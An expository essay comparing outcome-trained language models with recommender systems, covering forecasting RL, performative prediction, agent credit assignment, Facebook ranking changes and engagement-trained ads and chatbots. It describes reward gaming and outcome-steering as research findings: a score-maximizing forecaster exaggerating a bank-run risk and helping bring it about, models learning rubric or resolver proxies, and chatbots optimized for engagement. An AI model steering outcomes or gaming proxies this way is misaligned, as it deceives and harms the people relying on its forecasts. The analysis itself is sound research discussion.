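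The trained model was tested on 293 questions written by people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its forecasts were scored on two measures. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
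|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.2472 | 0.2175 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.2390 | 0.2289 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.2111 | 0.1905 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.1793 | 0.1042 |

The untrained model did barely better than answering 50% every time, which makes the improvement look more impressive than it is. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes. If the same was true of these 293, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Slightly more than half of the gain could then have come from learning that most questions resolve no. The rest would need some ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

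### Where outcome-trained forecasters stand

Later work in 2026 has mostly used stronger models and let them do more of the research. In March, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* described how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 archived questions. On a scale where forecasting 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the share of yes answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so the model had learned far more than the base rate. Mantic's research system had gathered evidence for each question beforehand. Without that system and its forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points.

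Ye and colleagues trained the model to search for its own evidence, and made several forecasting tasks from each event by using different forecast dates. For example, a question that was open from August to December can be used for forecasts as of September, October and November. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher than Turtel and colleagues' because many of the questions have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the errors on all of them.

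In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also put web search inside the training loop, using 2,113 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Their small model scored 0.254 on 265 new questions (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model, though the paper presents its result as beating the frontier. The questions were hard because the researchers had kept only those on which the market still had no clear favourite, but the market's prices scored 0.189. When the researchers gave the models those prices, every model's forecasts moved close to them and none reliably beat them.

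There is little evidence that a trained forecaster can beat a prediction market. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reported a 10% return from simulated bets on Polymarket, but the total profit was $52, and simulated bets can't affect the market price. Training on archived outcomes clearly improves forecasts, though so far it has mainly brought smaller or weaker models up to the level of the best general ones.

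Even with the archive, forecasters also have to wait for outcomes that take years. A question can train a model only if the model doesn't already know the answer, so the event must come after the model's training data ends. Afifi and colleagues used cutoffs 7 to 90 days before the answer. An archived question with a five-year horizon would need a model whose knowledge stopped five years ago, and each new model makes more of the archive unusable.

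One project, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does wait for outcomes, though only overnight. It gave small models 500 questions each evening about the next day, such as the high temperature in Dallas, stored their forecasts, and updated the models once the answers came in. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training. On average, about 36% of the questions had no answer in time, and the system discarded them.

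### When a forecast changes the event

Scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property site Zillow, whose house price estimates affect sale prices.

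In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a probability p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, match the probability of a run once they are published. All three are honest, but under the log score 10% and 90% both average −0.33 while 60% averages −0.67, because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. A forecast of about 97% scores best, averaging about −0.25, but publishing it makes a run only about 94% likely. An AI that maximized its score would therefore exaggerate the danger and help to bring down the bank.

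Sometimes no honest forecast exists. In Boeken and colleagues' simplified Covid example, officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and the order always works, so a forecast of 80% leads to few cases and a forecast of 20% leads to many. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. But only the forecast for the option officials choose can be tested, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally still fail to ensure honest forecasts. The audio app has the same problem, because nobody observes what would have followed the other choice.

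Training on an archive gives the model no incentive to steer the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that honest forecasts score best if the outcome stays fixed while the model chooses its forecast, and the outcomes in an archive have already happened. A newspaper's AI that forecasts bank runs might still cause one after release, but its training would never have rewarded it for doing so.

The protection weakens if the developer keeps retraining on events that earlier forecasts affected. In the bank example, suppose each new version learns the probability that the last version's forecast produced. If the first forecast is 65%, later forecasts drift up to 90%, but if it is 55%, they drift down to 10%. Although each version only learns to match its data, the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. A developer who chose among versions by their live scores would directly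 select for steering the outcome. Turtel and colleagues say they are exploring such feedback loops in deployment but have not evaluated them.

How often a forecast affects its own outcome depends on who sees it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that predictions are performative whenever they concern people, which seems too broad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an older distinction by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani between public predictions and private ones, which have no effect on events. A forecast inside a training run is private. If the forecast were about a bank and millions of depositors read it, it could greatly affect what happens to the bank, but publishing a hurricane forecast wouldn't change the hurricane's path.

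### Proxies inside the archive

Even when the model can't affect an event, it is trained on someone's record of the event, which may be wrong. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 answers from their automated resolver and found four mistakes, for an estimated error rate of about 4.9% (plausible range 1.6% to 9.8%). If a resolver flipped 5% of answers at random, the best-scoring forecast for an event with a true chance of 99% would be about 94%. Random mistakes therefore make a model too cautious about near-certain events. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the model can learn to predict the resolver's answers instead of what actually happens.

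The choice of questions also distorts the signal. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on a question that already has an answer can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Questions written from news reports favor things that happened, because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. In one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts to pick the right answer more than 80% of the time.

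In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. They generated about 745,000 questions from news articles and kept 52,183. More than 40% of the questions that passed a first round of filtering still contained the answer in their own text. Chandak and colleagues also note that Qwen3 has no official knowledge cutoff and came out in April 2025. Turtel and colleagues' tests begin in February 2025, so the model's original training data may include reports of some of the events. However, the model had the same data behind it before forecasting training and did poorly, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

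Training with a sound scoring rule can also produce an unwanted habit. Chandak and colleagues asked open questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and at first scored the answers only with a version of the Brier score. The trained model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero in about 40% of cases. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scored only 0.01 on average, and "Unknown" scored 0, so the model gained little by guessing. Adding one point for a correct answer raised that average to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores best by stating its confidence honestly.

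These flaws resemble the proxy problems of recommenders, but they are easier to find. A developer can write new questions, wait a few weeks and have people check the answers, while a company has no comparably quick way to learn whether a feed changes its users over two years.

Some developers have nevertheless chosen to go back to fast proxies. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 680 questions that were still open, so that the model couldn't find the answers online. Since nobody knew the outcomes, the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for good forecasting work. One argument for this is that a single outcome is a noisy measure of reasoning, since a careful forecast of 70% looks wrong three times in ten. But a rubric measures whether reasoning looks good, and forecasters trained on one could learn to satisfy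 it without becoming more accurate. The record of recommenders trained on proxies is therefore relevant again, even though the model can't affect the event it forecasts.

### Most work for agents has influenceable outcomes

Forecasting is a small part of what people want from language models. A useful test is whether a different answer from the model could have changed the outcome.

| Task | Delayed outcome | Can an archive score a new answer? |
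|---|---|---|
| Privately forecast a court ruling | The ruling | Yes |
| Publish a forecast of a bank run | Whether the run happens | Only if few depositors act on it |
| Estimate a patient's risk before treatment | Whether the patient falls ill | Not if doctors act on the estimate |
| Advise a wholesaler on stock | The quarter's profit | No |
| Tutor a pupil for an exam | The exam result | No |

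Most of the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose, such as resting heart rate, exam results and profit, belong with the last two rows. A good forecaster would help with these tasks, but they require more than forecasting. It could learn from past records what usually follows when wholesalers cut their stock, but those wholesalers had their own reasons for cutting it, and the records don't show what would have happened if they hadn't.

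The recommender record therefore provides little evidence about training on settled, exogenous events with a proper scoring rule, as long as few people act on the forecasts. The developer doesn't need a surrogate to avoid waiting for outcomes, and the model can't raise its score by changing a user. The 27% fall in Turtel and colleagues' Brier score is an improvement on the delayed outcome itself, whereas recommender companies mostly report gains on a surrogate. This success is not evidence that training on profits or returning users will work equally well. For those outcomes, developers of language models lack the same information as developers of recommenders, and the first of the six possible differences between the two kinds of system disappears.

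## Choosing from a catalogue, writing free text and taking actions

Learning from an outcome the system can influence is much easier if the same action comes up many times. An audio app can suggest one podcast to thousands of people and average what they do over the next 60 days. A language model rarely writes the same advice twice, and an agent's early steps change the situation it faces in later ones.

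### How Spotify scores a podcast

Maystre and colleagues describe the clearest public case of a recommender that learns from a delayed outcome directly. Their system suggests podcasts that a listener has never played, and it ranks them by

score = P(first listen) × (1 + expected later listening days)

The first factor is a short-term prediction that Spotify already had. The second is the day of the first listen plus the expected number of days, out of the following 59, on which the listener returns to the show. A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and 2 expected later days scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. A show with a 6% chance and 9 later days scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.60. A system that ranked by the chance of a first listen would choose the first show, but the second should produce twice as many days of listening.

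To estimate the later days, Spotify's engineers start from a list of numbers that summarizes each listener's taste. For each show, they find the people who discovered it more than 60 days ago and count how often each one came back. They then fit a list of numbers for the show so that combining it with each listener's list reproduces those counts as closely as possible. In the first live test, the median show had about 7,000 past discoveries to learn from.

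The score credits the recommendation with the whole habit, which would be wrong if people were going to find the show anyway. To check this, Spotify had its system choose a show for some people without displaying it. These people were about a tenth as likely to discover the show as people who saw the recommendation.

### Two live tests

The first test used a banner on the app's home screen. In each of twelve markets, editors picked between 3 and 74 shows. Over one week, each user got a single recommendation, either from the old system, which maximized first listens, or from one of three versions of the long-term score. For about 37% of users, all four would have chosen the same show, so the comparison covers the other 63%. Among them, the main version of the long-term score produced fewer first listens than the old system. But over 60 days, the users who got its recommendations spent 81%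 more minutes with the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days. The median rose by a similar amount, so the gain didn't come from only a few devoted fans.

Those minutes all come from one show per person, and a listener might have dropped another podcast to make room for it. The second test addressed this by changing a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks, with tens of thousands of shows eligible. In week 8, people with the new ranking spent 1.7% more time on all podcasts, including shows the row had never displayed. The number of people who had found a lasting favorite, meaning a new show they played on at least three days and for two hours in total, rose by 5.4%. The benefit took many weeks to build, so an ordinary two-week launch test would have underestimated it.

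Spotify's 1.7% gain from one row of its app is large compared with the 0.03% rise in sessions from Meta's survey model. Unlike Google and Meta, Spotify also measured the delayed outcome itself at the end of the delay. Its result is therefore the best public evidence that a recommender can learn from outcomes two months away. However, the result covers only podcasts, and some of the extra listening may have replaced music.

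### Two assumptions and a large saving in data

The method depends on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that recommending one show has no effect on later listening to any other. Maystre and colleagues accept that this is probably false, because a good suggestion can displace other listening or lead to more of it, and a bad one can make someone close the app. The rise in total podcast listening suggests displacement didn't cancel the benefit.

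The second assumption is that people who have just played a show for the first time will behave the same way however they found it. This lets Spotify learn about banner recommendations from people who found the show by searching. Surrogates need the same kind of assumption, and here the researchers could test it. Their predictions, fitted on discoveries from across the app, almost perfectly matched the listening that followed banner recommendations.

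To see how much data the assumptions save, the researchers went back to the first test and tried to tell the old system from the new one in three ways:

- They compared the total minutes that people spent on all podcasts over 60 days.
- They compared only the minutes spent on the recommended show.
- They multiplied the rate of first listens by the average listening that followed a discovery, which they took from a separate set of 7,000 discoveries.

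If the assumptions hold, all three methods should give the same difference on average, but their random errors differ in size. Even with a sample of 2.56 million, the first method couldn't distinguish the two systems. Its typical random error was more than 350 times that of the third. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the first method would need more than 120,000 (350²) times as much data to match the third.

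That number compares only noise, leaving out any error the assumptions introduce, and its baseline is the crudest method. Still, there were just two options, the old system and the new one, and Spotify couldn't tell them apart by total listening even after trying each on an enormous number of people. The second method did far better with the same users because it measured a narrower outcome. Spotify's success therefore required an outcome tied to the item as well as an item that reached many people.

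### Answers that almost never repeat

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁵⁰⁰, possible answers of 500 tokens. Spotify had tens of thousands of shows to choose from for its row, and a large video platform has millions of videos.

The raw count exaggerates the difference, because most sequences are gibberish that a model would never write. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the number of next tokens a model effectively chooses among at each point. If the branching factor averages B over N tokens, the model effectively chooses among about Bᴺ answers. In some of the models they tested, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If it stayed at 1.2 throughout,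 a 500-token answer would still have about 10⁴⁰ versions. The branching factor would have to average about 1.02 to reduce that number to 20,000, roughly the scale of Spotify's row.

Answers can also differ in wording but share an idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. If answers cluster like this, a developer could pool results by cluster instead of by exact text. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the two-cluster finding. Its reanalysis found one dominant image and a long tail of others. It also found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas exceeded the original paper's threshold for similarity.

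Pooling by that measure would therefore mix the results of different advice. "Hold less stock" and "hold less stock, except of salad" are nearly the same text, but perhaps only the first would make the produce wholesaler lose its restaurant customers.

### One result for a hundred steps

Agents make the problem harder because a single result depends on many actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that agents typically take between ten and more than a hundred turns per task. A turn is one output from the model and the response it gets. In one software-engineering setup, runs averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

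*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that giving every step the same credit reinforces useless steps in successful runs and suppresses useful steps in failed ones. With a fixed menu of actions, these errors would average out over enough runs. But an agent's action doesn't have a fixed value. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent looking for a software bug, where the same search or test command can be decisive under one theory of the cause and irrelevant under another.

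The log of a run may not even show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its runs, for reasons the log doesn't record, and every run succeeds. The restarts may have prevented failures in those runs and would have been harmless in the others. Or they may have been unnecessary and would have caused the other runs to fail. The logs are identical in both cases. Zhang proves the general point with a similar example. More logs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but rerunning the task from a saved state could.

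Spotify's score also estimates the value of one recommendation assuming the rest of the app stays the same. Training an agent changes all of its steps at once, so the value of an early step changes as the later steps do. For example, a search that finds the right document helps little if the model can't yet use it.

### Comparing attempts from the same start

Developers can compare the final rewards of several attempts at one task, as the standard training method does, instead of averaging over many users. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison of individual steps taken from exactly the same state, such as the same page of search results in a simulated shop, whether in different attempts or at different points in one attempt.

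Suppose the agent clicks the second product on a page of results, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first product and buys it. In another attempt, it goes from the same page to the next page of results and never finds the product. The method puts clicking the first product, clicking the second and going to the next page in one group because the agent took all three actions from the same page. Clicking the first product gets the most credit, clicking the second gets somewhat less because success came later, and going to the next page gets none. The method improved results by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and by more than 9% on WebShop, the simulated shop.

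A page of search results here plays the same role as a podcast at Spotify. But the method works only if states recur, and *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that 30% to 36% of steps had no match even in ALFWorld, which is a small environment. The method can fail badly on the open web. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) used it to train a small model, which then answered 13% of the questions correctly on GAIA, a set of research questions. The model scored 34% after ordinary training on final rewards and 23% with no such training at all. In their other comparisons, the method scored between 2 points worse and 5 points better than ordinary training.

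Looser matching seems to help. Yin and colleagues treat two searches as the same if they return mostly the same documents, and they have the model cite earlier steps as important. A cited step gets extra credit if it recurs only in successful attempts and extra blame if it recurs only in failed ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step searching, their larger model answered 47% of questions correctly, against 41% for the next best method. The test had only 83 questions, so the gap is about five questions, averaged over three runs. *EG-GRPO* (2026) similarly groups steps by the evidence the agent has found so far, and relaxes the match in stages when exact matches are scarce.

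All of these methods need several attempts from the same starting point. A developer can repeatedly reset a simulated shop but cannot rerun a real wholesaler's spring quarter.

### Using a model to score the steps

The model also learns nothing from comparing attempts when they all fail. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, found that in the first round of training every attempt failed on 9 of 16 tasks in ALFWorld and 14 of 16 in WebShop.

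A reward model, a second model that scores answers, can fill the gap. It has usually learned from many other answers and their scores, so it can score new text. A process reward model scores individual steps. Fan and colleagues used a general-purpose model with no special training to estimate the probability that each step had made progress toward completing the task, and added this estimate to the usual training signal. The success rate rose from 66% to 90% on ALFWorld and from 59% to 72% on WebShop, and the scoring cost less than $20 per training run.

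The scores are a fast proxy, and on WebShop, rewarding high scores would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less, a failure recommender engineers would recognize. An untrained agent usually picks the wrong options and buys the wrong product, so those steps scored poorly, while searching and going back scored well. The researchers noticed this before training began and compared each step only with others of its kind, such as one purchase with another.

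The scoring model needs only general knowledge to judge that opening the fridge is a sensible way to find a potato, but to judge the advice to hold less stock, it would have to predict that restaurants would start leaving weeks later. If it didn't, training would teach the agent the same mistake.

Software has a more reliable alternative. *SWE-MILE* (2026) copies the agent's code partway through a run and puts the copy through the task's final tests, so that it can credit steps for measured progress. This is possible because the tests exist before the agent starts, whereas next quarter's accounts don't exist yet. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead waits for the result and works backwards, using a language model to review the finished run. Zhang warns that knowing how a run ended doesn't by itself separate a step's contribution from luck.

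### Partial credit from a worked solution

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans et al., 2026) shows why long tasks are hard to learn from their final result. Suppose a task has n parts, the model solves each with probability p, and only a complete solution earns a reward. The chance of a reward is then pⁿ. If p is 0.9, the model succeeds in 35% of attempts with 10 parts, 0.5% with 50, and about one in 38,000 with 100. The signal-to-noise ratio of each training update shrinks in proportion to the square root of that chance. In many real tasks, the chance of success is higher than pⁿ because an agent can notice a mistake and try again.

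Their remedy uses one worked solution for each problem:

1. Break the solution into intermediate results, such as the lemmas of a proof.
2. Divide the model's attempt into segments, and after each one count how many of those results the attempt has reached.
3. Reward each segment by the increase in the count.
4. If an attempt reaches a later result by another route, count the earlier results that led to it as well. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching everything.

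The last rule stops the model from getting more reward by collecting intermediate results than by solving the problem. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward is also the best under the final reward if the problem can be solved reliably. They tested the method on artificial math problems of three lengths.

| Success rate | Short problems | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 6% | 6% |
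| Reward for the final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Partial credit for each segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

Partial credit did not improve results on the short problems, where another method that used worked solutions reached 83%, but it was clearly the best method on the longer ones. The gains on real math were smaller. Success on the training problems was 26%, compared with 20% for the final-answer reward, but on the 2025 AIME competition it was 54%, compared with 56%. The models were small, so these results are weak evidence about what the largest models could learn.

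The method assumes that progress is permanent, which is reasonable in mathematics because a lemma stays proved. But an agent that acts in the world can undo its own progress by deleting a file or losing a customer. The developer also needs a solution that somebody has already found. Unlike a proof, a plan that earned a wholesaler a good profit last spring may not work again.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

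A defender of the analogy could reply that large recommenders don't depend on repetition either. A catalogue of millions of items contains many that few people have seen, so engineers have to apply what they learned from similar items. For example, when a show has few past discoveries, Spotify pulls its estimate toward an informed guess. A language model has the same ability to a much greater degree. All its answers come from one network, so training on one answer also changes how it responds to related questions, and it starts with extensive knowledge of how businesses and people behave.

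A model evidently doesn't need to repeat an answer to learn from outcomes. Turtel and colleagues' forecaster improved on new questions after learning from events that each happened only once.

However, each of those outcomes directly tested a forecast. A quarter's profit is a much noisier test of one piece of advice, and better generalization doesn't remove that noise. Spotify's exercise had only two options, so there was nothing to generalize across, and total listening still didn't distinguish them.

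Training on slow outcomes should therefore work first where a result can be traced to a specific piece of the model's work. For code, a developer could check whether the lines the model wrote are still in use after 60 days and how many repairs they needed. A customer's subscription renewal is more like total listening, because it depends on everything else that happened in those months.

The wholesaler could likewise track spoilage and orders for only the products whose stock it cut. But Spotify's first assumption would be riskier here, since a restaurant that doesn't get its salad may move its whole account to another supplier. Spotify's second test could detect such side effects because it measured all podcast listening. A developer who trains on a narrow outcome needs a similar check on the broad one. For an agent that runs the entire business, a narrow outcome would be hard to find, because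 the agent's purchases, prices and deliveries all affect the same customers.

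## Who produces the content

Spotify's system could suggest only podcasts that somebody had already recorded. Every recommender has this limit, so the worst thing it can show a user is the worst item that someone has made and the platform's filters have missed. On a large platform this limit excludes little, because millions of videos include something awful on almost any subject. But the people who made those videos were addressing an audience and did not know an individual viewer's private circumstances, such as debts or a quarrel with a sister.

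A change in a recommender's ranking at first only reorders existing posts. It then affects what people make, because creators notice which of their posts reach people and make more like those. Training a language model changes the content directly, because the model writes it.

Experiments that change only some viewers' feeds don't measure how publishers would respond to a new ranking, because publishers keep writing for the old one. Even for the long-running chronological feeds that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the platforms didn't estimate the effect on producers.

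### Facebook asks for more conversation

The best-documented case of creators adapting is Facebook's 2018 switch to favoring "meaningful social interactions". Publishers and political parties reported changing what they posted in response. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the episode from internal documents. In public, Mark Zuckerberg said the change would bring friends and family closer and would probably reduce the time people spent on Facebook. According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service.

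Under Facebook's internal point system, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. According to Digiday's *‘This change will take some time to figure out’*, Facebook told publishers more simply that comments, shares and messages would count for more than reactions and likes.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would have had the same weight as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and animal posts struggled to find an audience, and Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

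Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

All of this testimony comes from people with an interest in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party that has become more hostile may prefer to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, before the ranking changed. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Still, the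 Polish estimate is specific, and Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously enough to propose changes.

Facebook was slow to act on them. Tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, so by the usual measures it was working. In spring 2020, more than two years after the change, Facebook weakened the part of the formula that favored posts likely to draw comments and shares as they passed from user to user, but only for posts about health and civic affairs. Staff wanted to extend the fix to other subjects, but Zuckerberg didn't want to if it would materially reduce the interactions the formula was meant to increase.

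### How fast publishers react

Firmer evidence comes from a later change, announced by Facebook on July 19, 2022, to reduce political content in people's feeds. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) compared newspapers' Facebook posts with the print headlines of the same articles, and scored the political slant of each by how often Democrats or Republicans in Congress used its phrases. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with a 0.71-point larger gap in slant between the headline and the post. Over the next three weeks, that figure fell to 0.41. Views per post dropped by about a quarter, but readers who saw a post were as likely to engage with it as before. This suggests that editors were responding to the algorithm rather than to a change in readers' tastes.

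Shen concludes that newspapers had been adding slant online to get more views. In a mathematical model of readers, newspapers and the algorithm, changing the algorithm would remove about 90% of the added slant. The headlines show clearly that editors reacted within weeks of the announcement, but less clearly that they had been adding slant before it. In another of Shen's regressions, posts about stories with strongly slanted print headlines became more slanted after the announcement, relative to other posts, apparently because editors had stopped rewriting those headlines.

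Publishers seem to supply more of whatever the ranking favors, so their adaptation can also improve what people see. Facebook changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to favor informative news. Using print editions as the comparison, Garz and Szucs (2023) found in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* that German newspapers then posted about 30% more substantive political news on Facebook.

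A platform can try to measure these effects by randomizing creators instead of viewers, but creators compete for the same views. If a new algorithm helps half of them, some of the views they gain come from the other half, and a comparison of the two halves counts those views as a benefit. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) reports an experiment on Weixin Channels, a short-video platform, in which this comparison made a new algorithm look significantly better, although the true effect of giving it to everyone was significantly negative.

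A language model developer mostly avoids this problem. If it randomly assigns users to versions of the model, each user gets replies from only one version, and those replies can differ without any outside author first noticing the change.

### Why good posts carry clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a mathematical model of creators competing for exposure. Each creator makes one post and decides how much effort to put into quality, q, and into tricks such as clickbait, g. In a simple version, with numbers chosen for illustration,

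engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + 0.1g

value to the user = 1 + q − g

The platform shows the post with the highest engagement, as long as its value to the user isn't negative, because the user would ignore a post with negative value. A creator gets a payoff of 1 if their post reaches the user.

| Post | Quality | Tricks | Cost | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
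| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Clickbait | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good, with clickbait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 2 | 0 |

When a platform selects posts by engagement, creators add as much clickbait as the user will tolerate, because it takes little effort. After that, they can gain engagement only by improving the post, which lets them add more clickbait. Good posts therefore carry more clickbait than bad ones, and the user gets almost no benefit from the extra quality. If the platform chose at random, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or clickbait, and the user would get a plain post worth 1.

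Making tricks more expensive doesn't necessarily help, because creators still need them to compete and then have less left to spend on quality. In this example, the average quality of what the user sees falls as the cost of tricks rises.

Immorlica and colleagues checked the link between tricks and quality on tweets that 1,730 people had rated. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed. This is weak support, because they used likes to measure quality, and a tweet can get likes for being angry. They also assume in their model that users know what a post is worth before they open it. This assumption favors platforms, because clickbait works on people who don't know.

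*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) showed in a model that personalized recommendations can lead creators to specialize in different tastes. But a creator pays to make each item once, so its audience must be large enough to justify the cost. A language model's reply costs so little to generate that it can be written for a single reader.

### Ads trained on clicks

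Meta has a tool that rewrites advertisers' text, and it was the first published case at this scale of a language model trained on what the public did with its kind of output. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called AdLlama as follows:

1. They collected old ads for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and audience, and noted which text in each pair got more clicks per view.
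2. They trained a reward model to predict the winner.
3. They used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for length because it tended to write too much.

For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 US advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a version that only imitated good examples, and created about 640,000 ad variations. Clicks per view were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% versus 3.1%), although the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, perhaps because they liked its suggestions more.

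Advertisers mostly want sales, but Jiang and colleagues found purchases too rare and noisy to train on, so they used clicks as a proxy. Advertisers with AdLlama were competing with advertisers without it for the same people's attention, so the gain might shrink if everyone had it. The training used a single round of old data, mostly from ads that people had written, so the model never learned from the effects of its own text.

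Without training of this kind, language models seem to misjudge what people engage with. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared 1.17 million answers from three platforms with answers that models wrote for different levels of engagement. When asked for more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning, but the answers that did well with real users were more emotional and expressive. A model trained on clicks would probably move toward that style, as the Polish party did.

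### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on the app's logs to predict how a user would react to a reply. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the reward model picked one. In effect, the reward model was a recommender with a catalogue of four items that the chatbot had just written.

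The researchers tried three targets for the reward model: that the user would continue the conversation, that the user wouldn't ask for a different reply, and both together. For each target, they followed at least 10,000 new users for 30 days and compared them with users who had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
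|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first target produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. A developer that wanted retention but chose between the first two targets by conversation length would have picked the worse one. The reward models evaluated single replies and had no data on which users came back on day 30, so this is also a case of fast signals improving a slow outcome, which the company then measured.

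The gains are relative, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying retention rate. If 10% of users would have returned anyway, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%. The paper also reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of some numbers. But the differences are much larger than the margins of error, about 4.5 points.

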